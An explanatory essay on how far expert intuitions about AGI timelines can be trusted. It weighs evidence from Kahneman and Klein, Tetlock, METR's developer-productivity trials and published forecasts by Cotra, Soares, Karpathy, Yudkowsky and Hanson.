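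Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by who had made them. The share that put AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% for people working specifically on AGI, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The groups are small, and these figures don't show which group was more accurate.

The study's simpler finding, that experts' dates were often 50 years apart, doesn't depend on the labels. With dates that far apart, many must be wrong. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that the predictions could still be informative as a collection, even when many of them are not individually.

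### Which mistakes people notice

Simon and Minsky are famous partly because their predictions were bold and wrong. Donald Michie surveyed researchers in the early 1970s, and his results suggest that most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014. His survey reached about ten times as many people as are known to have published a prediction before 1980. But Armstrong and Sotala's data count a survey as one prediction, the same as a remark by one person. Early AI researchers therefore look more optimistic in hindsight than they were as a group.

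Recent records have a different bias, toward underestimates, because many forecasts are checked before their deadlines. A panel's year-end forecast is shown to be too low as soon as a model passes it, but nobody can be sure it was too high until the year ends. FRI's programming result is open to this bias because it was announced within months. Olympiad gold is better evidence because its four-year window was almost over.

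Forecasters need questions they can score, so they tend to use benchmarks that companies are already trying to beat. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. No panel has been scored on whether a model can learn a job over six months, because no accepted test exists. Past forecasts therefore provide little evidence about the obstacles that Patel and Sutskever care about.

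AI can also pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to indicate. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* predicted that once AI could beat people at mathematics, little else that was fundamental would remain. AI won the medal in time, but in November 2026, models far better at mathematics than the medal winners still fell short of the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Chess and the first two versions of ARC-AGI misled people in the same way, since high scores on one test did not carry over to the next. A sceptic who said in 2021 that olympiad gold was far away was wrong about the medal, but may still have been right that the abilities they thought it required were far away.

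### Order or dates?

Experts have been better at predicting the order in which AI would solve similar problems than at predicting when it would solve them. Most people thought draughts was easier than chess and chess easier than Go, and programs overtook the human champions in that order. In mathematics, AI reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, then gold, and later solved hard Erdős problems. Researchers predicted these sequences correctly, but their dates were wrong by anywhere from a few years to several decades.

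Rankings of difficulty across different kinds of ability have been much less accurate. In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would manage particular tasks. The median answers put folding laundry like a shop assistant about six years away, writing a high-school essay about ten, and matching the best students in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, about 34. The actual order was almost the reverse. ChatGPT was writing passable essays by the end of 2022. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam, where the best student got 90. Household robots are still missing. The reversal is another example of Moravec's paradox, which he had described in a book 28 years before the survey.

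Armstrong and Sotala suggested that dates are fairly predictable when a problem needs only work and money, and unpredictable when it needs a new insight. Driving doesn't fit the first part, because by 2015 it seemed to need mostly work and money, yet its engineers' predictions were still off by years. Go needed a better idea, and Coulom's guess was far off, as the second part would suggest. But the idea came earlier than he expected, so needing an insight doesn't necessarily delay a solution.

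Most disputes about what still stands between present systems and AGI require experts to compare the difficulty of unlike abilities, which they judge less reliably. LeCun, Patel and Karpathy are comparing physical understanding with lasting memory and dependability, which have little in common. A roboticist who says that handling cloth is harder than stacking boxes deserves more trust than one who says it is harder than inventing a theorem.

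## When is an expert's intuition reliable?

A roboticist can compare how hard cloth and boxes are for robots to handle, because robots attempt both in the laboratory and the roboticist can see which they drop. Hardly anyone has watched machines learn both to fold laundry and to invent theorems. In a joint paper subtitled "A Failure to Disagree", the psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman agreed that the chance to observe such results matters more than how confident the expert feels. They had expected to disagree about most things, because Klein had spent much of his career admiring experts' intuition and Kahneman had spent much of his documenting its failures.

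*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must have stable regularities, so that what a person can observe now is a real sign of what will happen. The expert must also have learned those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

### Firefighters, nurses and army officers

Klein studied commanders of firefighting crews. He expected them to compare two options, but they usually thought of only one, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. Over more than ten years of fighting fires, they had learned how flames spread and which signs mean a house may collapse.

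An expert's intuition probably contains real knowledge if it can be taught to someone else. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers went through specific cases with them and found a set of signs, some of which were missing from the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then used these findings to train new nurses.

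Kahneman and Klein borrow their explanation of skilled intuition from Herbert Simon, who considered it a form of recognition. Something in the situation matches a pattern in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. Simon helped estimate that chess masters know 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and need about 10,000 hours of practice to learn them. He understood chess players very well, but his prediction of when a computer would become chess champion was off by thirty years.

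As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. After testing and interviewing a candidate, he felt sure he could tell how well they would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain about them. He named this the illusion of validity. People often feel confident because their information fits together, even when the information is poor. An AI researcher might therefore feel as sure about a forecast for 2035 as about the result of an experiment they are running this afternoon.

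Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease he had predicted. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with such misleading feedback "wicked".

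### Tetlock's political experts

Long-range political forecasting is Kahneman and Klein's main example of a task that fails the first condition. Their evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who followed experts' forecasts for almost 20 years. Collins describes a typical question from *Expert Political Judgment*, in which the expert divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

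Tetlock analysed 82,361 predictions by 284 experts, according to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*. About 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* reports that the experts had 12 years of experience on average but barely did better than someone who gave all three possible outcomes equal odds. They did slightly worse than simple formulas that predicted more of the same, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*.

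Kahneman and Klein go too far in concluding that history is too complex to forecast. Tetlock's experts clearly beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. One plausible reason is that a weapons programme takes years and leaves signs a specialist can recognise. The same may be true of data centres, so a specialist might forecast the growth of computing power fairly well without being able to forecast what it will lead to.

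### Skill at one task and not the next

In *Competence in experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau argued that competence depends on the task as well as the person. He found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. The good performers tended to judge things that stay the same, in repetitive tasks that they could break into parts and get feedback on. The poor performers more often had to predict human behaviour in changing situations.

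Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of his lists. Auditors, for example, may judge unpaid bills well and signs of fraud badly. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning real skill at some tasks in a field and none at others, and they think it is the rule in most professions. Experts, like everyone else, find it hard to see where their skill ends. A financial analyst who is good at predicting whether a company will do well may have no skill in judging whether its shares are cheap.

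AI research includes both tasks that suit expert intuition and tasks that don't. Researchers can repeat experiments, measure the results and break the experiments into components. But the systems change quickly. The transformer dates from 2017, so nobody has more than about nine years of experience with it. Forecasting AGI also requires predicting how investors and governments will behave.

### Four judgements an AI researcher makes

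The table shows roughly how many times in a 30-year career a researcher would find out whether a judgement was right, if they did three small training runs a week and spent 1,000 hours a year trying out new ideas.

| Judgement | Wait for an answer | Answers in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Will this small training run diverge? | Hours or days | about 4,500 |
| Will this idea beat the existing method? | Weeks | about 290 |
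| Which research direction will matter in five years? | Five years | 6, if taken one after another |
| When will AGI arrive? | Unknown | none before it arrives |

A training run diverges when the loss climbs out of control. One common cause is taking steps that are too big. Consider a single weight, *w*, and a loss of *w*²/2, which is lowest when *w* is zero. Each training step subtracts *η* times the slope of the loss. The slope is *w*, so the new weight is (1 − *η*)*w*. If *η* is 0.5, the weight halves at every step and training succeeds. If *η* is 2.5, each step multiplies the weight by −1.5, so it switches sign and grows every time. Large networks are much more complicated, but too big a step causes similar trouble in them. Judging whether a step is too big meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition, at least for small runs. A researcher may see only one or two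 of the largest runs in a year, and those can fail in ways that small ones don't.

Research ideas take longer to test than chess moves. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, report that expert researchers needed an average of 103.4 hours to carry out each of a set of new ideas. At that rate, a researcher could test about 97 ideas in the 10,000 hours a chess master takes to learn the game. The feedback is also less clear, because a programming mistake can make a good idea fail.

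Researchers get very little feedback on their judgements about research directions, and some of it is misleading. A researcher can follow several directions at once, but a single surprise, such as the success of language models, may determine how most of them turn out. Senior researchers also influence which directions get money and staff, and a well-funded direction usually produces something. The head of a laboratory, like the typhoid doctor, can then mistake a result they helped to cause for confirmation of their judgement.

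Researchers who predict when AGI will arrive learn each year only that it has not arrived yet. They can practise on nearer milestones, but predicting when AI will pass a test is different from predicting what will follow, as chess and olympiad mathematics showed.

### Can researchers pick the better idea?

Wen and colleagues tested the second judgement in the table directly. They took pairs of ideas from AI conference papers, such as two methods for getting around a model's safeguards. Each paper had compared its pair on at least three benchmarks, and the idea that won on more of them counted as the better one.

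They then recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, who had published 18.6 papers on average. The researchers judged 45 pairs of ideas from written descriptions that didn't include results. Five people judged each pair, all in their own area, and spent about nine minutes on each judgement. The majority chose the better idea in 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, which is about what one would expect by chance.

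Taking only the best performer on each of the five topics raised the score to 60%. This doesn't show that some participants were more skilled than others, because Wen and colleagues picked the best performers using the same answers that produced the score. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the best of them would get about 69% right on average.

The researchers also voted with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if five people voted by tossing coins. The chance rate is above 50% because each vote helps to form the majority. The researchers' intuitions were therefore little help in choosing between these ideas, and not very similar to one another.

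The test was small, so these votes are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 63%. It was also harder than ordinary research often is, because both ideas in a pair came from the published literature and somebody had already weeded out most of the hopeless ones. A working researcher can also think for longer than nine minutes and run a small experiment before judging an idea. The result casts doubt on researchers' ability to rank respectable ideas on paper, which is only part of research taste.

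Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas, told it which idea in each pair had won, and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It did better than the experts, choosing correctly in 29 of their 45 pairs (64.4%) and in 77% of the full test set of 1,585. Models without this training did about as well as chance. So the outcomes seem to follow patterns, and researchers seem to miss them mainly because they get too little feedback. One person would need about 310 years of full-time work to carry out 6,000 ideas at 103.4 hours each.

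Kahneman and Klein would have expected this, because statistical methods can find weak signs that people miss and use them consistently. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, in which such methods beat human judges in 63 and lost in eight. But Wen and colleagues could not rule out that their model relied on accidental features of the descriptions. It scored 63.6% on 33 unpublished comparisons, which could be luck. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models on the same sort of question, using results from public leaderboards.

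In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview usually beat the human researchers. That may be less impressive than it sounds if people often choose little better than chance, as the experts' poor score suggests. However, Anthropic's researchers were making decisions in their own work, where they may have had better information.

### Developers who felt faster

Programmers find out quickly whether their code works, but almost never how long the same job would have taken done another way. So even an excellent programmer gets little practice at judging how much time a tool has saved.

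Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this in a trial for METR. Sixteen developers chose 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the experimenters randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

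The size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A month after the paper came out, METR (2025) said it considered people's poor estimates a "much more robust" lesson than the slowdown, which it suspected might not generalize.

That caution was sensible. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks now took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals included no effect, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

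The true savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and other developers refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date as a measure of present tools, but the second experiment doesn't refute the finding that developers misjudged their own speed.

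In a May survey, METR (2026) again asked people to estimate how AI affected their own work. Respondents said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The original trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers down, was under way in March 2025. The two results don't contradict each other, because the trial studied different people and measured speed rather than value. Still, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it looked at, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

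In arguments about the remaining obstacles, researchers inside AI companies often cite how much faster they work. Anthropic's staff estimated their own gains, which is the kind of judgement that the developers in the trial got wrong. The staff may well be faster, but their estimates are poor evidence of how much faster.

### Is forecasting AGI anyone's field?

Linus Pauling, who won Nobel prizes for chemistry and peace, later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Researchers tested the treatment and found that it did not have the effects he claimed. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses Pauling as an example of an expert who passes judgement in a field where he lacks competence. Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, and an expert as someone with enough evidence to answer them reliably or responsibly and enough skill to interpret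 that evidence.

People often go beyond their expertise without noticing, because many questions span several fields. Explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs, for instance, takes geology and climate science as well as the study of fossils. Forecasting the arrival of AGI also takes several kinds of expertise. Researchers who train neural networks learn a lot about one part of the question, but much less about how many chips the world will produce, which abilities human work requires, or how to turn uncertain evidence into a probability. Few economists or professional forecasters, meanwhile, have trained a large model.

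Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer. An AI researcher could claim that the other fields have nothing relevant to add, but chip supply and human abilities plainly matter. They could claim that evidence from machine learning alone settles the question, but then they would have to explain why well-informed colleagues still disagree. Or they could claim that their skills carry over to the other fields.

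Skills sometimes carry over. In a 1941 experiment, boys in Cincinnati shot at an underwater target with air guns. Those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters moved the target to a new depth, because the same principle applied at both depths. A researcher who knows how loss falls with computing power has a similar principle for forecasting a larger model's loss, but no established principle connects that loss with the ability to do a lawyer's job.

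Forecasting is partly a separate skill. Tetlock later helped to run the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes the finding that the best forecasters were more intelligent, knew more about politics and thought more open-mindedly, and that they benefited from training in probability and from working in teams. They were good partly because they knew the subject, so a forecaster can't simply replace the specialist. Some superforecasters, for example, were more surprised by language models than the experts were.

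In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, Noahpinion objects to Ballantyne by asking who gets to draw the boundaries of expertise. The objection has some force for AGI. If the question were assigned to machine-learning researchers, they could dismiss an economist's doubts as trespassing, even though their own expertise covers only part of it. The timing of AGI is better treated as a question without established experts. Many people can answer parts of it responsibly, but nobody has shown that they can answer the whole question reliably.

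Ballantyne recommends that people in this position learn the other fields or confine their confident answers to narrower questions. They can also make conditional claims, such as "If training compute grows tenfold, I expect this kind of error to become rare," and leave others to estimate whether the compute will grow.

### Knowing what is difficult

Outsiders still have reason to listen to AI researchers. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock called it a "somewhat dangerous misreading" to use his results as a reason not to listen to experts about Brexit. Experts who forecast badly may still know which difficulties are real. Ballantyne thinks experts are well placed to see what is known and unknown in their field, and Kahneman and Klein consider it a mark of true expertise to notice when a case fits no familiar pattern.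 Rémi Coulom, for example, correctly identified what Go programs lacked, although he was years off in predicting when they would succeed.

This reply works best for claims that present systems lack some ability. A researcher can give a model a task, watch it fail, change one thing and try again within hours. Yann LeCun, for example, worked on video prediction for years and got plenty of feedback on how hard it was with the methods he tried.

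His experience is weaker evidence about whether AGI needs a model of the physical world, because nobody has built an AGI with or without one. It is also limited evidence about what scaling will fix. OpenAI has released four numbered generations since GPT-2, from GPT-3 to GPT-6, so anyone predicting which weaknesses would remain in the next generation has had only about four chances to learn from the result.

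Experts' knowledge of AI's limitations also goes out of date. Unlike a geologist's observations of rocks, observations of a model's failures in 2023 may be a poor guide to how its successors perform. A specialist's report that AI can't do something is much more useful if it names the model, the task and the date of the last attempt.

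## Why trust some of your own intuitions and not others?

A researcher who accepts that their expertise is patchy still has to decide which of their intuitions to act on. Several people who forecast AI have publicly explained how they do this. They disagree about both the method and the answer, and some have since seen where they went wrong.

### When experts stop naming obstacles

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on whether power-seeking AI might cause an existential catastrophe. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and Carlsmith responded to almost every line. Soares estimated a more than 80% chance of AGI within about 50 years, partly because experts had stopped making some of their earlier claims.

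Soares argued that experts can point to specific technical hurdles when a technology is very far away. Fifteen years earlier, people had said AGI was distant because machines couldn't recognise images, play Go or StarCraft, resolve Winograd schemas or write simple programs. Machines could now do nearly all of these things, and the only barriers people could still name were "intangibles". He didn't conclude that AGI was imminent. He knew of no project on the brink, and he accepted that the world might look much the same when a technology is close as when it is "a little far". But he thought that if some group built AGI in two years, he would have no right to complain that other things should have happened first.

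Carlsmith replied that people can only name the hurdles in a technology they understand fairly well. Engineers know enough about very fast interstellar spacecraft to discuss what fuel and materials one would need. He thought the AI field was "groping around", and he wouldn't trust it to recognise a hurdle even if there were one. He added that someone could have made Soares's argument decades earlier about image recognition or Go, since nobody could name a specific hurdle to automating those either. He asked whether Soares would have said in advance that image recognition and Go had to come before AGI. If not, it was hard to see how they differed from the many tasks AI still couldn't do.

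Soares answered that he had in mind things the human brain does easily in half a second. When programs could search a game tree but couldn't pick out the shapes in a picture, AI was clearly not on the brink of AGI, and he felt that no remaining hurdle was as convincing a sign that AGI was far off. He conceded that he had exaggerated slightly, because he still expected some kinds of theorem proving to come just before the end. He had mainly noticed that people at conferences, who before about 2014 had boldly said what AI couldn't do, had since become nervous about being pinned down.

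Carlsmith has the better argument about how to interpret experts' silence on the remaining obstacles. People may stop naming obstacles because few are left, because they don't understand the problem, or because they were embarrassed when the last obstacle they named was overcome. Embarrassment explains the nervousness Soares describes in researchers at least as well as the nearness of advanced AI does. The silence also wasn't complete, since the experts in Carla Zoe Cremer's 2021 study named dozens of limitations. Soares could fairly call many of those intangible, but an intangible obstacle can still take decades to overcome.

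Soares is more persuasive about the old arguments. If "AI can't even do this" has failed several times as a reason to expect AGI to be far off, the next version of that argument deserves less weight. Carlsmith partly agreed, and said he wouldn't be that shocked if AGI came within five years, though he called two years "pushing it".

People can now begin to check one of Soares's intuitions. He wrote that good versions of computer programming and theorem proving were "a hair's breadth away from full AGI". By November 2026 AI had proved hard Erdős conjectures and was writing most of Anthropic's code, yet no model Epoch tested met Epoch's standard for an employee. Either AGI is now very close or this intuition was wrong. Soares could still say that these are not the good versions he meant, which is a reason to define words like "good" before the results come in.

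### Being surprised in both directions

Soares also described correcting himself by adjusting his beliefs until he was surprised by fast AI progress about as often as by slow progress. He ended up expecting a lot of progress. Carlsmith was broadly sympathetic.

The rule makes sense because anyone who expects to be surprised by fast progress next year should raise their forecast today. Half of all results should exceed a good median forecast. If a forecaster's medians are right, five independent results in a row have only a 1-in-32 chance of all exceeding them, so when that happens, the medians are more likely too low.

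In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR describes having to make this correction early that year. On 14 January she had forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model then managed tasks of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December. She allowed for a possible recent speed-up and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40.

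In February METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. That was already more than half the growth she had expected for the whole year, counted in doublings. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but she had other evidence too. Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run), projects that would take a person weeks or months. She raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours. METR's tasks have since proved too short to test either of her forecasts properly.

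Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar run of surprises in software engineering (SWE). Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both performed well above the writer's expectations. Those two surprises were only a modest reason to revise the forecasts, because some models are bound to be large improvements. Opus 4.6 then beat expectations that the writer had already raised, which is better evidence that the forecasting method itself is biased.

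One weakness of balancing surprises is that people notice surprises mainly where somebody is measuring. Cotra and the Redwood writer were both judging software, where progress has been fastest. Someone who expected rapid progress in household robots would have been disappointed year after year. A researcher should therefore balance surprises separately for each kind of ability, and shouldn't let a run of good years in programming raise their expectations for everything else.

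### The part Cotra had studied least

Cotra's earlier forecast is a better test of whether people know which of their intuitions are weak. In 2020, at Open Philanthropy, she estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, using comparisons such as the human brain's computing power, and then worked out when someone could afford it. She put the chance of transformative AI by 2052 at 50%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

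Cotra wrote that, of her model's four main parts, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. She based that part mostly on one paper about image recognition, then assumed somewhat slower progress for several listed reasons. It turned out to contain her largest error. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that algorithms improved by about 200% a year, rather than the roughly 30% she had assumed. Largely for that reason, effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. The model required a gain of roughly twelve orders of magnitude, which takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold.

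It is too early to tell whether Cotra's 2052 date is wrong, because AGI hasn't arrived, though the blog treats it as a mistake too. Her mistake about algorithms is firmer evidence because researchers have since measured algorithmic progress, if only roughly. When she published the forecast, Cotra said which of her judgements rested on the least work, but anyone who quoted only the date left out that warning.

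### A decade from Karpathy, no date from Yudkowsky

Andrej Karpathy based his forecast on intuition, not a model of this kind. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the interviewer asked him why the missing abilities he had listed would take ten years to build, and not one or fifty. Karpathy said he had spent about 15 years watching people make predictions and seeing how they turned out. The problems seemed tractable but difficult to him, and "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me".

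This is an outside view drawn from memory. His 15 years gave him real feedback, but less than that span suggests, because only ten-year predictions made in the first five years had time to come due. Nobody can check which predictions he remembered or how he weighted them.

He now thinks he made one of his own bets far too early. At OpenAI, years before ChatGPT, he worked on an agent meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys and clicked almost at random, so it hardly ever earned a reward to learn from. He now thinks it needed the understanding that a language model gets from pretraining, and developers now build such agents on top of language models. He had doubted that playing games would lead to AGI, and he chose the right thing to build instead but started too soon. That experience gives him good reason to add years to his next estimate, although one failure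 doesn't show how many.

Karpathy also said he had been reacting to "over-prediction" in the industry. He has described his timelines as five to ten times more pessimistic than those of the people around him. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that this implies Karpathy's acquaintances expect AGI in a year or two. The people thezvi follows mostly expected it in four to ten years, and among them Karpathy would hardly count as a pessimist. If Karpathy's estimate of "a decade" is partly a correction to what he hears from his acquaintances, it is not quite independent of their views, and he might have named a different number if he had different friends.

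Eliezer Yudkowsky, by contrast, declined to name a year. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue from December 2021, he argued with imaginary versions of several forecasters, including the Open Philanthropy staff behind Cotra's report, and told them that "timing this stuff is just plain hard". He thought that if AGI came as late as 2040, its makers would have built it using methods that nobody in 2021 knew. He expected that someone would then look back and say AGI had arrived on trend, but that nobody could have known beforehand which trend they would pick.

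Yudkowsky feared that turning his intuitions into probabilities would produce numbers "stupider than my intuitions". But he acknowledged that his behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050. He had also offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously, according to Astral Codex Ten. Only weeks before the dialogue, he had put a probability on an AI olympiad gold medal in his bet with Paul Christiano.

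So Yudkowsky gave a number for a contest that would be over within four years and withheld one for AGI. That fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since he would soon learn whether he was right about the contest but not about AGI. Another reason to withhold a number is that an intuition can draw on more than its holder can put into a model, and people tend to hold on to a number once they've heard it. But nobody can score a forecast of "well before 2050" until then, and meanwhile the intuition still guides what its holder does. Yudkowsky's reasons have had mixed results so far. Astral Codex Ten reports no new paradigm of the kind he expected but argues that he was right to expect AGI sooner than Cotra did.

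### Hanson's question about your own subfield

The economist Robin Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), proposed asking experts about something closer to what they know. He would ask people with at least 20 years in a subfield how far it had come in that time, as a share of the distance to human ability, and whether progress was speeding up. They had to judge the subfield as it was defined 20 years earlier, because otherwise they might redefine it to fit whatever had worked.

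Hanson was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. He guessed 5–10% for the probability-related work he knew best, and he put the question to experts he met over the next five years. The table shows some of their answers, from AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014). The last column assumes a constant pace, so 5% in 20 years means 400 years in total, with 380 remaining.

| Expert and subfield | Progress in 20 years | Pace | Years left at a constant pace |
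|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie, language (2013) | 20% | not given | 80 |
| Henry Kautz, language (2016) | 10% | speeding up | 180 |
| Francesca Rossi, constraint reasoning (2015) | 10% | slowing down | 180 |
| Melanie Mitchell, analogical reasoning (2012) | 5% | steady | 380 |
| Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping (2014) | under 1% | speeding up | over 1,980 |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) extended all the answers in this way and got a median of 372 years from 2020, or the year 2392. It then did the same with a similar question from AI Impacts' 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers and got a median of only 36 years. The answers of the eight respondents with at least 20 years in their subfield implied 142 years, while those of the 69 with less than ten implied 24.

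Most of the progress may have been recent, so veterans were averaging it with many slow years. Newcomers may also overrate the progress they have seen. The survey can't separate these explanations, but 67% of respondents said their subfield was speeding up, which supports the first explanation.

This is also the main objection to Hanson's arithmetic. Suppose a field has covered 5% of the distance after 20 years, and the total then doubles every two years. It needs 4.3 more doublings, so it finishes in under nine years, instead of 380 at the old pace. Hanson assumes a fairly steady pace partly because he thinks progress in AI is unlikely to come in large lumps, as he explains in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. But a steady pace in the past may have depended on inputs that were growing fast. If compute grew a thousandfold every 20 years, another 372 years would multiply it by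 about 10⁵⁶. Starting from GPT-3, that would allow a training run of roughly 10⁷⁹ operations. One of the estimates in Cotra's report put the computation done by all animal brains throughout evolution at about 10⁴⁵ operations. It's hard to believe that matching people would take so much more computation than evolving them did. Hanson could reply that extra compute is useless without ideas for using it, but then the pace would depend on ideas, and nobody has shown that those arrive steadily either.

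A deeper problem with the question is that an expert can't know a field has come 5% of the way without knowing the whole distance, including the part nobody has travelled. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson recalled that impressive AI demonstrations persuaded him in 1983 that machines were close to human ability, so he left graduate school in physics to work on them. He says he learned from this that "we are quite bad at judging distances in this terrain". That is as good a reason to distrust an estimate of 5%, and his own median of about 2150, as it is to distrust excitement about new demonstrations.

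The answers look better if read only as a ranking. Of the experts in the table, those in language reported the most progress and the one in grasping the least. Since then, language AI has advanced enormously, while we still lack domestic robots. By contrast, when AI Impacts asked researchers in 2016 about many kinds of task at once, they put laundry and essays in the wrong order. Analogical reasoning fits the ranking less well, because Mitchell put progress at only 5% and AI can now solve most of Chollet's puzzles. The evidence is thin, since it comes from around 15 people Hanson happened to meet, but asking specialists about their own subfields may be a better way to compare obstacles than asking everyone about all of them.

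### Five reasons for uneven trust

Judging by these accounts, the most important questions to ask about an intuition are whether its holder has received feedback on similar judgements and how far the topic is from their daily work. Karpathy has had years of feedback on which methods train well, but very little on forecasts that span decades.

People also confuse "I can't see how to do this", which describes what they can imagine, with "nobody will do it soon". Optimists make the reverse mistake when they go from "I can't see what is in the way" to "nothing is in the way", as Conjecture's staff arguably did in 2023. Both feelings are strongest in people who haven't looked closely at the problem.

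Your own motives are harder to examine. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to explain why very high estimates of AI risk made him uneasy. He worried that putting the feeling into words would lead him to invent reasons for it, so he wanted to give some weight to the unease itself. He also felt social pressure to accept the arguments of people around him. Cotra may have felt a milder form of this pressure. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and other forecasters told her that seemed a bit high. After Opus 4.6 came out, she thought her estimate was about right again.

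Finally, it matters whether the intuition predicted anything before the result was known. The table applies all five tests.

| Intuition | Feedback | Distance from daily work | What may distort it | What it predicts | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Today's models can't do this task" | Within hours | None | Pride in one's own skill | Failure on fresh examples | High, until the next model |
| "My project will solve this within a year" | About once a year | Small | Hope and funding | A result by a date | Fair on the approach, low on the date |
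| "I can't see how anyone will solve this" | Only when somebody does | Varies | Taking one's own ignorance for difficulty | Usually nothing | Low as a forecast |
| "I can't see what is still in the way" | Slow and unclear | Large | The same, plus loyalty to an employer | Usually nothing | Low as a forecast |
| "AGI is about ten years away" | None for years | Very large | Reacting to colleagues' dates | Nothing soon | Very low |

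Distrusting an intuition is a reason to be less certain, not to believe the opposite. Someone who discounts their own "I can't see how anyone will solve this" should become less sure when it will be solved, not start expecting a solution next year. They can also make the intuition more useful by using it to make a shorter-term prediction. A researcher who can't see how language models will ever learn on the job could name three things that next year's models will still fail to do, then check whether they fail.

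### How far an intuition should move you

Suppose you think an obstacle has a 50% chance of remaining in three years, and then you have an intuition that it will remain. How much that intuition should change your estimate depends on how often you have the same intuition about obstacles that are overcome in that time.

Suppose that 100 of 200 such obstacles will stand and the other 100 will fall. If you have the intuition "it will stand" about 90 of those that stand and 60 of those that fall, you will be right 90 times out of 150, so the intuition should raise your confidence that an obstacle will stand only from 50% to 60%. If you have it about only 15 of those that fall, you will be right 90 times out of 105, and it should raise your confidence to 86%.

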